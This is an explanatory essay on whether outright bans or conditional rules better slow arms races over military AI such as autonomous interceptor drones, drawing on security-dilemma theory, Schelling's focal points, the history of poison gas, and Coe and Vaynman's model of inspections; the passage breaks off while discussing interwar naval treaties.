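# Do bans on whole categories of AI capability slow arms races between states better than case-by-case rules?

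## What is defensive escalation, and what would it mean to ban a category of AI capability?

Defensive escalation is an arms build-up in which each side acts mainly from fear of the other. It can happen even if neither government wants a war or an advantage. One buys weapons to protect itself, and the other, which cannot see the motive, buys weapons too. Scholars of international relations also call this a spiral. Governments have long tried to slow spirals with agreements that limit particular weapons. Now that armies are putting artificial intelligence into drones and command systems, people are proposing limits on AI as well.

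A categorical ban forbids a defined class of capability, test or use in all circumstances. A case-by-case rule permits a capability under certain conditions, or requires each system or use to be assessed individually. No study directly compares the two for AI, so any view about which better slows an arms race has to rest on theories of why states arm and on the history of older weapons.

### The security dilemma

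The theory goes back to Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), which describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the process has no stopping point. Herz wrote with the atomic bomb in mind, but he thought the pattern was as old as human society.

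*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines a security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and it explains when the problem is severe and when it is mild. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have fewer options like that. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade. Other governments had to plan for this whatever Britain intended. The spiral can therefore begin without anyone being foolish or paranoid. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) calls the dilemma the "rational foundation" for the idea that states seeking only security can end up as rivals.

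Suppose State A stations AI-directed interceptor drones along its border with State B to shoot down attack drones. B can watch them fly, but it cannot see whether the same aircraft, perhaps with different software, could also hit its radar stations. If B assumes they cannot and is wrong, it may lose those stations on the first day of a war. So B builds more drones of its own, which gives A more drones to fear.

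Ukraine already flies aircraft with this double use. Its LITAVR interceptor steers itself through the final approach while the pilot controls only the speed, and it can also attack ground targets, according to Censor.net's *Defense Ministry speaks about Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone with homing system*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Interceptor and loitering munition*, describes a newer model, TALION, as mainly an interceptor that can also serve as a strike drone. Ukraine is at war and advertises both roles, but a state at peace might intend only the defensive one, and its neighbour would still have to wonder whether the aircraft were also meant for attack.

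### Arming from fear and arming for advantage

Jervis explained the logic with a story from Rousseau, the stag hunt. Several hunters surround a stag. If everyone stays in place, they will all eat well, but if one man runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will stay at his post only if he expects the others to stay at theirs.

The prisoner's dilemma has a very similar layout, but in it each player most prefers to take advantage of the other. The table shows how much state A values each outcome in the two games. The numbers are illustrative, but their order follows Jervis, and B's values mirror A's.

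| What happens | Value to A in a stag hunt | Value to A in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| A arms, B holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B arms | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better for A only when *p* is greater than two-thirds. If A is only 60 percent sure that B will hold back, A arms, although both states would rather that neither did. B makes the same calculation, so both arm and get 2 each instead of 4.

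If being caught unarmed becomes more dangerous, so that the 0 in the bottom row changes to −6, A must be about 89 percent sure that B will hold back before it does so itself. This is why Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because the sea gave it time to react. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait to see how things turned out.

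Trust does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A gets more by arming even if it is sure that B will hold back (4 against 3). A also gets more by arming if B arms (2 against 0). Jervis points out that this changes if the game repeats indefinitely, because a state may then give up the power to cheat if its rival does too. But a rule for a prisoner's dilemma has to leave a state worse off if it cheats, whereas in a stag hunt it may be enough to let each side see that the other is holding back.

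It is unclear which game a given AI rivalry resembles. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks) would be a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They assume that states put their own survival first and understand the dangers of the technology. If a government cares more about dominance than survival, or doubts the dangers, the payoffs change.

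Officials have sometimes written out rankings of this sort. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and he favoured building. He did not consider the outcome in which neither built, which is what an agreement would have aimed for.

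### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis thought the danger of a security dilemma depends mostly on two things. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, a state can answer its neighbour's build-up with a smaller one, the neighbour can respond with one smaller still, and the race gradually stops. A large gain from striking first can also turn a crisis into a war that nobody planned.

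Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between offense and defense, and they can be badly wrong. Before 1914, most European governments expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis suggests that if the powers had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

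The other condition is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell an offensive or forbidden capability from a defensive or permitted one. If the two look different, a state can protect itself without frightening others, and its neighbours get some warning when it starts buying offensive capabilities. Jervis ranks this above the balance between offence and defence because, he says, a defensive advantage only softens the security dilemma, while a clear difference between the two postures "comes close to abolishing it". Together the two conditions give four situations.

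| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | The most dangerous case. States that only want safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists, but states can often be safe at the same time. Jervis puts most of history here. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | States can arm without alarming each other, but conquest may still be easy. They have to watch for signs of attack. | The safest case. Peaceful states buy defences, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it builds. |

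A's interceptors belong in the top row, because B cannot tell what they are for. The column is harder to settle, because it depends on who has the advantage. Euromaidan Press, in *One more entry in fast-filling interceptor lineup* (2026), reports that Ukrainian interceptors destroyed a record 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026. Defence by drone evidently works on a very large scale. But the figure doesn't show how many Russian drones got through or what each side spent, and one would need to know both to choose the column.

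Even an interceptor that could never hit anything on the ground might worry B. Anti-aircraft weapons can be part of an attack if they move forward with the troops, even though they have to wait for enemy aircraft to arrive. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Fixed defences are less alarming, which is why military experts at a disarmament conference between the world wars treated immobile weapons as fit only for defending a state's own territory.

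Diplomats in those years argued about whether anyone could draw such a line. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon's character depended on which end of it you were facing. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that a blurred border does not stop people from recognising the ground well to either side of it. If Simon was right, the obvious deal for states that are all content with the status quo is to ban the weapons most useful for attack. Jervis admits that such treaties have been rare. He suggests this is because states are not always willing to guarantee each other's safety and because offensive weapons are hard to identify. Both would be problems for a ban on an AI capability.

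### When the rival is not afraid

Some states may arm because they want something, rather than out of fear. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) compares several theories of what causes war. One attributes it to particular governments, such as those with an aggressive ideology or those whose leaders find a foreign quarrel useful at home. Reassuring such a state achieves little, since fear did not cause its build-up, and restraint by its rivals may make its task easier. On this theory, the purpose of arms control is to hold dangerous states back while peaceful ones keep their lead.

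According to the same article, some scholars also doubt that anyone can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising ones, and others doubt that governments pay much attention to the difference when they make foreign policy. The historical evidence has not settled the matter.

Jervis saw that aggressors want defences too. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister predicted in 1936 that Central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer get in. The forts were both defensive and a preparation for expansion. B might suspect, perhaps correctly, that A's interceptors serve the same purpose.

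Europe has been having this argument since September 2025, when ministers from about ten EU countries agreed to prioritise a "drone wall" after a series of airspace violations. AFP's *Russia blasts EU's 'drone wall' defence plans* (2025) quotes the Russian foreign ministry's warning that the plan would raise military and political tensions. Shelton's *EU drone defense system operational in two years* (2025) reports that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, presented the build-up as forced on Europe. Zvenyhorodskyi's *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (2026) argues that Moscow is testing Europe's defences with drone incursions and could use drones on a much larger scale once the war in Ukraine pauses. Moscow denies breaching the airspace. Its objection to the wall is weak evidence of its motives, because it would object whether it felt threatened or wanted its neighbours undefended.

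Many rivalries probably contain some of each. Jervis says the British were right that the German fleet before the First World War was a weapon against them, but that they overlooked how far their own navy already held German trade and colonies hostage. A rule that works only when every state is frightened and honest would have been of limited use there, because it would also have needed to expose a state that was neither.

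### What a ban would cover

A categorical ban might forbid every drone that picks its own targets, including A's interceptors. A case-by-case rule might allow the interceptors as long as a human approves each strike. NATO has adopted a similar condition for the network of sensors and drones it is planning along 3,500 kilometres of its border with Russia and Belarus. AI will control fleets of drones, but human operators will make the final decision on strikes, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* (2026).

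An outsider can hardly check either rule. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one, and that a state could change the software as soon as inspectors left. They suggest, among other options, defining the banned category by something visible. For example, states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, smart or dumb. B could check that ban more easily, but A would lose its interceptors if they were small enough to be covered. If A instead let B's inspectors examine the software, B might learn how to defeat the interceptors.

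An absolute ban can be narrow or wide, depending on how it defines the category. Campaigners praised the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty for eliminating an entire category of weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that the category consisted of land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and that the treaty bound only two countries.

States also have to choose which stage a rule applies to. Lamberth and Scharre stress that arms control can apply at any stage from research to battlefield use.

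| Stage | An existing limit | The same line for A's interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Rare. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes near it by restricting access to the underlying technology. | No work on software that lets a drone find its own targets |
| Development | The land mine ban, which also covers production and stockpiles | No building of drones with that software |
| Testing | National pledges against destructive anti-satellite missile tests | No trials against targets on the ground |
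| Possession | New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals | No more than 500 interceptors |
| Deployment | The Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor | No interceptors within 50 kilometres of the border |
| Use | The protocol on blinding lasers | No strikes on ground targets |

The choice matters for defensive escalation because B reacts to what A could do. If a rule covers only use, A keeps its drones and B still has to plan for A breaking the rule. A limit on development would remove more of the threat, but research and development are easy to hide. Much AI work is also dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Software that steers an interceptor, for example, may have much in common with software that steers a delivery drone.

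The table also shows why real agreements rarely fit entirely into one type. A rule that keeps interceptors 50 kilometres from the border categorically bans stationing them in a strip of land, but conditionally permits owning them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, but lets them run civilian reactors under inspection. A and B could similarly ban drones that attack people on their own and allow interceptors on agreed terms. Governments have discussed such mixtures for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

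Both categorical bans and case-by-case rules can take the form of a treaty or a political pledge. States sometimes also limit themselves without a formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre cite the tacit understanding that led the United States and the Soviet Union to show restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. In their reading of the historical record, legal status has made little difference to whether limits succeed. States comply mostly because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind, although a written agreement can help by making clear what counts as a violation. If they are right, that fear may explain much of a famous ban's success, and it could in principle sustain a case-by-case rule as well.

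## Why might a bright line calm a rivalry better than a flexible rule?

If states keep their agreements mainly because they fear retaliation, that fear could support either a flexible rule or a complete ban. But a ban can make it clearer what would provoke retaliation, and retaliation deters a rival only if both sides know this. If states A and B have banned a certain kind of drone, B breaks the agreement by having one. Under a flexible rule, whether B has broken the agreement depends on what the drone is for, who controls it and perhaps what A did recently.

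### Why rivals settle on zero

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) examined how people coordinate when they cannot talk. Suppose two men are in a plane, and one idly remarks that if he ever had to find somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. The plane then fails, and they parachute out and land far apart. Both will probably go to the hill, even if the second man thought the idea was stupid, because it is the only place each knows the other has in mind. Schelling calls an outcome that stands out in this way a focal point.

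He thought that enemies who want to limit a war face a similar problem. "No gas" is a simple rule, but a rule that allows some gas has to specify how much, where and in what circumstances. The two sides could allow gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these limits might be fairer than a total ban. But if they cannot negotiate, each has to guess which limit the other would accept, and a wrong guess may ruin the chance of any limit. A total ban is the limit that both will think of without discussing it.

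Schelling concluded that the terms of an unspoken agreement must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. If A and B cap interceptors at 500, someone will ask why the number isn't 400 or 600. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but if he retreats to 49, his opponent will expect him to keep retreating.

Schelling wrote that focal points show where to look for the terms of an agreement, but not how likely the parties are to reach one. He also thought focal points have less force when people can talk. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints passages from his later book *Arms and Influence*, in which he wrote that unspoken bargaining leaves "little room for fine print". Diplomats, by contrast, can spend years defining a complicated limit on AI and then write it down. The argument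 from focal points is therefore strongest for wars, crises and informal restraint. It is weaker for a treaty, although negotiators with too many possible compromises may also welcome an obvious one.

### What a sighting tells the other side

A ban can also make a rival's actions easier to interpret. Suppose states A and B ban small armed drones, and A watches B's side of the border for them. A initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is hostile. A has a 50 percent chance of spotting a drone if B is hostile and a 2 percent chance if B is peaceful, which allows for mistakes and disobedient units. Under a permissive rule, a peaceful B may also keep drones for approved purposes, so the chance of spotting one rises from 2 to 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning works with others.

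Suppose that, of 1,000 rivals like B, 200 are hostile and 800 are peaceful. Under the ban, A would spot drones in 100 of the hostile states and 16 of the peaceful ones. A state where A spots drones is therefore probably hostile, since 100 of those 116 states are. Under the permissive rule, A would spot drones in 100 hostile states and 320 peaceful ones, so a sighting would be much weaker evidence of hostility, since only 100 of those 420 states are hostile.

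| | Chance that A spots a drone | A's estimate that B is hostile after a sighting | A's estimate after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete ban** | 12% | 86% | 11% |
| **Permissive rule** | 42% | 24% | 17% |

A learns more from what it sees under the ban, so seeing nothing reassures it more and seeing something alarms it more. The ban does not make A less suspicious on average, because A's possible estimates, weighted by how often it would reach each one, average 20 percent under either rule, the same as its starting estimate.

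Whether this calms the rivalry depends on what A stands to lose. In the stag hunt from the previous section, A held back if it was more than two-thirds sure that B would. If a peaceful B always holds back, A is at least 76 percent sure under the permissive rule whatever it sees, so it never arms. Under the ban it arms after a sighting, and about one in seven of those sightings is a false alarm. If being caught unarmed is worse, so that the 0 in that table becomes −4, A needs to be about 86 percent sure. It is never that sure under the permissive rule, but under the ban it is 89 percent sure whenever it sees nothing, which is most of the time, so it can hold back. With the −6 from the earlier example, A would need slightly more confidence than even the ban provides.

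The result also depends on what A can see. If B hides its drones so well that A has only a 5 percent chance of spotting them, seeing none leaves A's estimate at 19.5 percent, so the ban barely reassures A. A ban on software might well have this problem. If A often mistakes delivery drones for armed ones, and so has a 20 percent chance of a false sighting when B is peaceful, a sighting raises its estimate only to 38 percent. In both cases the ban is clear, but A cannot tell whether B is complying.

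False alarms may be rare under a ban, but they could be more dangerous than under a looser rule. Schelling thought that if everyone expects a war to escalate rapidly after the first nuclear explosion, that expectation could make rapid escalation more likely. He also suggested that enemies may respect a limit partly because they doubt they could find another in time if that one failed.

### How exceptions grow

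A flexible rule can loosen without anyone openly breaking it. In passages reprinted by Isegoria, Schelling imagines a war in which the two sides allow themselves a few nuclear weapons. If ten are acceptable, he asks, why not eleven, or twenty? He argues that a commander who has destroyed one especially important target will find a second that is almost as important. Lamberth and Scharre likewise warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), their report for the Center for a New American Security, that ambiguous agreements can lead to widespread use of the weapons they were meant to limit.

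Something similar could happen if A and B require a human to approve each drone strike. During a heavy attack, A might let an operator approve ten strikes at once, and later all the strikes in a certain area. B could object at any stage but would have trouble saying which step broke the rule. If they had banned the drones, B could object to the first drone.

Permission also affects what armed forces buy. A military that is allowed to use a weapon in some circumstances has a reason to stock it, train with it and plan around it, and will then be reluctant to give it up. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that weapons may be easier to ban when armed forces do not yet rely on them. For the same reason, they expect military uses of AI to be harder to regulate once they are in service.

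They also think simple rules help to stigmatise a weapon. If a rule forbids the whole class, people can condemn its use without first working out whether a particular use was justified. The stigma doesn't have to be logical. In their CNAS report, they say it is unclear why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war, yet prohibitions on poison are ancient and cut across cultures.

A stigma can grow without a treaty. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, and Schelling thought this set a precedent that made later use harder. By 1964 President Johnson could point to nineteen years in which no nation had used them. Schelling adds that if the United States had wanted to be free to use them later, it would have had a strong case for using some in Korea, even without a military need, to make them seem ordinary.

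### Poison gas in the two world wars

An 1899 agreement banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but not other ways of releasing it. In April 1915, at the Second Battle of Ypres, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, and Germany claimed that this was legal. Lamberth and Scharre agree that the rule technically allowed it. They also think Germany may have been motivated partly by France's experiments with tear gas grenades earlier in the war.

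Both sides then went further. The political scientist Morrow (2009) recounts in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that French use of gas was minor and decentralised at first, but became more intensive and centrally directed from the Battle of Verdun in 1916. Germany and the Western Allies also fired gas shells, which the 1899 agreement clearly prohibited.

This is close to the gradual stretching that advocates of bright lines fear, and a rule against all gas would at least have denied Germany its excuse. But Germany later did exactly what the rule forbade, so the loophole cannot explain everything, and a broader ban might have failed too. Lamberth and Scharre point out that nobody knew before the war how useful gas would be, and that Germany was looking for a weapon that could win the war.

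The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by prohibiting the use of gas in war altogether. In the Second World War, the European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Schelling credited both the treaty, which gave the two sides an agreement they could keep if they wanted to, and the threat of retaliation with gas, which gave them a reason to keep it.

Other wars support him. Japan used gas extensively against China from 1937, when China had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. Iraq used mustard gas against Iran in 1983. The rule "no gas" was just as simple in Asia as in Europe, so simplicity was evidently not enough to prevent gas from being used.

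The Geneva Protocol also didn't stop states from planning for gas warfare. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. A state that reserves the right to reply with gas needs a stockpile, and a rival that sees the stockpile has to prepare for a gas attack. The rule may have helped to prevent the use of gas, but it gave frightened states little reason to stop producing it.

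### What the comparative studies measured

Lamberth and Scharre conclude from a survey of past agreements that states have generally complied better in wartime with complete bans than with rules allowing some uses. They cite the bans on land mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons as successes, and say the limits on submarines and bombing fared worse. They count an agreement as at least partly successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used.

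They reached this conclusion by comparing historical cases, without statistically controlling for other differences between the weapons. They also note that, as an exception, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several complicated missile treaties, which had the advantages of needing only two parties and limiting weapons in peacetime. An arms race between two rivals is also a peacetime problem, so this exception may be more relevant to defensive escalation than the wartime rule.

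Lamberth and Scharre rely partly on Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. According to his later book draft, he and his assistants scored each state's conduct towards each enemy on nine subjects, including gas and germ weapons, bombing, prisoners and civilians. They judged how serious the violations were and how often they happened, and Morrow sorted the results into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 percent fell into the highest level and 6 percent into the lowest.

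Enemies tended to behave alike. In more than 90 percent of the comparisons, the two sides were no more than one level apart. After one side's first violation, there was almost a five-in-six chance that the other would commit one within five days. Morrow did not trace individual exchanges, so he cannot show that each response was a reprisal, but the timing fits his view that states comply because they expect the other side to respond in kind.

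Of the eight subjects Morrow ranked, gas and germ weapons had the best record and the treatment of civilians had the worst. He attributes this to commanders' control over the weapons, so it may be weaker evidence for bright lines than it looks. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, whereas anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Governments therefore find it easier to keep a promise about gas, and their enemies can be more confident that a gas attack was deliberate.

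The rest of the ranking fits his explanation better. The rule against killing prisoners is about as absolute as the rule against gas, yet the treatment of prisoners had the second-worst record. Conduct at sea came third and bombing fourth, although Lamberth and Scharre use both to illustrate the weakness of conditional rules.

Morrow's method also makes the ban on gas look more effective. He left a side out of the bombing figures if it had no aircraft, but he assumed that any state could have made chemical or biological weapons. When specialist histories reported no use of them, he recorded full compliance, even if nobody in that war had considered using gas.

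He did not record whether each rule was a complete ban, so his study cannot confirm Lamberth and Scharre's conclusion. His closest measure was whether an act clearly broke the law. His theory suggests that clear violations should provoke stronger responses, and they did when at least one side had not ratified the treaty. When both had ratified it, clarity made no difference, although legality was in real dispute in only ten of those cases. Neither study measured whether a ban made rivals less afraid of each other or led them to buy fewer weapons, as it would have to do to slow a spiral.

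### Bans that cover too much or too little

A simple line can ban things that nobody wanted to ban. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the report for CNAS, soldiers may not use riot control agents against enemy troops, although police may use them on rioting civilians. States banned expanding bullets in war in 1899, but police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through a person and hit a bystander.

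These oddities are tolerable, but a broad ban on a defensive system could make a rivalry worse. If A gives up its interceptors because the ban covers all small armed drones, it may feel less safe and build missiles to compensate. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof finds that bans are more likely to work when they are narrow and state clearly what they permit. With AI, narrowness and clarity may conflict, because B can recognise a small armed drone much more easily than the software inside it.

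A ban can also cover too little, as the 1899 agreement did when it covered one way of delivering gas but missed another. A ban on drones that attack without human approval might have the same weakness if an operator could comply by pressing a button every few minutes. A broader definition creates other problems. Lamberth and Scharre point out that "no AI" is much less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is, and they compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "no industrialization".

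A flexible rule could cope better with such surprises if the parties had a way to judge new cases, but it would also give them more to argue about. For example, a rule against any weapon with the effect of asphyxiating gas might have covered the gas cylinders used at Ypres, but the two sides would have had to agree on which effects counted.

### Would states have held back anyway?

Lamberth and Scharre think states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, meaning the suffering, indiscriminate harm or instability it causes. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons but also far more useful, and only chemical weapons are under a widely accepted ban. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

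If states mostly ban weapons they don't want, they will mostly comply, and the bans will look effective even if they changed nothing. The limits on submarines and bombers, by contrast, applied to weapons that states very much wanted. Testing whether the type of rule mattered would require comparing a complete ban with a conditional rule for equally valuable weapons.

Gas comes closest, because it was under a partial ban in the First World War and a complete ban on use in the Second. But by 1939 governments also knew what gas did and expected their enemies to use it in return. Any of this could explain their restraint. Gas did have military value, though. The report for CNAS points out that even the threat of it makes troops fight in masks, which restrict their breathing, vision and aim. It argues that many more states would have used gas if military value were all that mattered.

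Research on other laws of war does not settle whether treaties cause restraint. Morrow found that democracies behaved better when they had ratified the relevant treaty, while ratification made little difference to other states unless their enemy had ratified too. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2011) studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions were less likely to attack civilians deliberately.

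A treaty might still calm a rivalry without changing what anyone wants. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the published version of Morrow's book, the legal scholar Chilton explains that, on Morrow's theory, states reveal their preferences when they negotiate and ratify a treaty. This could help in a security dilemma, where A does not know what B wants. Suppose A again thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is hostile, and that 90 percent of peaceful states would sign a ban but only half of hostile ones would. If B signs, A's estimate of the chance that B is hostile falls to about 12 percent.

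Chilton warns that pressing states to ratify makes their signatures less informative. If pressure induced 85 percent of hostile states to sign, B's signature would leave A's estimate at 19 percent. Campaigning for every country to join a ban may therefore weaken one way it could reassure people.

The selection problem is probably serious for AI. Lamberth and Scharre observe that many armed forces expect AI to transform warfare and may not want to restrict it, even before they know what it can do. If a capability proves as valuable as they hope, the history of poison gas will be weak evidence of whether they would give it up.

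## Why can a limit of zero be harder to agree than a higher limit?

Two states may both be willing to give up a valuable weapon and still fail to agree on a ban, because each needs to know that the other has given it up. The more a state could gain from a secret breach, the more closely the two have to watch each other. One hidden bomb could decide a war against a rival with none, but it makes little difference against a rival with a hundred.

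Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of this problem. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save much of that by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they rarely agree to do so. This is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman reply that an honest state could end the secrecy by letting inspectors in. They therefore set out to explain why states so often refuse inspections.

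### How much detection a deal needs

In the model, state B can arm in secret and state A tries to watch it. They bargain in rounds over a prize both want, such as territory. A begins each round by either offering B a share of the prize or acting against B at some loss to itself, for example by attacking or building up its own arms. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can also try to arm during that round.

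A does not see that last choice. At the start of the next round, A gets a signal that may miss a real attempt but never gives a false alarm. If B's attempt succeeds, A finds out at once, but by then B is stronger and can demand a larger share.

In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A gives it a more generous share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. Suppose B admits no inspectors, so that A has only its satellites and spies. A deal can then work if, and only if,

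δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The values in the table are invented, to show how the condition behaves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a gain in the next round is worth, compared with the same gain now | 0.95 |
| λ | The chance that one round of secret effort gives B the weapon | 0.2 |
| τ | The chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
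| S | What the two states together save by having a deal | 4 |
| k | What one round of effort costs B | 0.2 |
| W − V | What B can expect once it has the weapon (W), less what it gets if A catches and punishes it (V) | 7 or 12 |

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the likely gain from trying minus the cost. The left side is what B risks by trying. S is the largest reward A could offer for good behaviour, and the bracket is the chance that B loses it, either because the attempt succeeds and A finds out or because it fails and A detects it.

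If B would gain 7 from success, the right side is 0.95 × 0.2 × 7 − 0.2, or 1.13. The left side is 0.76 + 3.04τ, so A's chance of detection in each round has to be at least about 0.12. If B would gain 12, the right side rises to 2.08 and the chance has to be at least about 0.43.

Neither figure is close to certainty. At 0.12, a state that kept trying would get its weapon before A caught it about two times in three, but trying would still not be worth the risk. When the weapon matters more, A has to catch the state more often to deter it.

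Coe and Vaynman write that holding a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because cheating on a limit of zero would shift the balance of power more. They infer this from their formula and do not test it. Their model assumes that state B either arms or does not, so it cannot compare a cap of a hundred with a ban.

A cap can also make cheating harder to detect, because A has to count the weapons, whereas under a ban finding a single one reveals a breach. If A's chance of detecting a breach were 0.45 under the ban and 0.10 under the cap, only the ban would work in this example.

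An arms race is also harder to stop than the example suggests, because both states can cheat. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The same saving then has to deter both states from cheating. If each could gain 7 by cheating, each would need about a 0.49 chance per round of detecting the other's cheating, instead of 0.12.

### What else the inspectors see

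B can raise A's chance of detecting a violation by admitting inspectors. But access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets an adversary can exploit, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. For example, an inspector who visits a base to check that it holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it.

It leads to a second condition. The deal must be worth more to A than attacking a B that has opened itself up, and worth more to B than shutting the inspectors out and arming. This is possible only if those two alternatives do not add up to more than the whole prize:

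1 + δW′ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W′ is what A can expect from a conflict with an inspected B, and V is what B gets without a deal. The 1 is the value of the current round, which the two have already divided. The right side is the total value of all the rounds, which is 20 in the example.

Suppose that without a deal, A and B end up in a conflict worth 12 to A and 4 to B, and that a deal would be worth 4 more in total. Suppose also that A can detect nothing from outside, and that each 0.1 of detection it gains from inspections shifts 0.5 of the conflict's value from B to A.

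| | Cheating gains 7 | Cheating gains 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Least detection that keeps B honest | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Most detection B can safely allow | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Workable range | 0.18 to 0.56 | None |

The first row is higher than before (0.18 instead of 0.12, and 0.63 instead of 0.43) because A must now get more from the deal to have a reason not to attack, which leaves less to reward B. In the left column, the two states have plenty of room to agree. In the right column, access that would satisfy A would expose B to attack, and access that B could accept would let B cheat, so both states will go on arming even though a deal would save them money.

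Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying, some level of access would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. So a limit of zero is possible in principle, but it fails when it requires close inspection and such inspection is dangerous. They expect the danger to be greatest for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and in closed states that keep other secrets at the same sites.

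### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three historical settings, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. None of the three compares a ban with a cap on the same weapon, so they provide direct evidence about inspections but only indirect evidence about whether a limit of zero is harder to agree than a higher one.

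After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had to establish that Iraq had no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. The United States could not rely on watching from outside, because Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and most of its biological programme came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

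The inspectors most needed to see the places where Saddam was most vulnerable. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site like these.

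Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Because of the ban, the refusal looked like proof of guilt, though Iraq had another reason for it.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. The recordings are good evidence of why Saddam turned inspectors away, but weaker evidence of what Washington would have done if he had let them in, since it also wanted him out of power.

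### Why the powers limited battleships and not armies

Between the world wars, the great powers signed treaties at Washington and London that limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their large warships. They also discussed armies and air forces but reached no agreement on either.

The naval treaties had no inspections because nobody needed them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. A navy might get away with adding a few extra tons, but that would not be enough to win a war.

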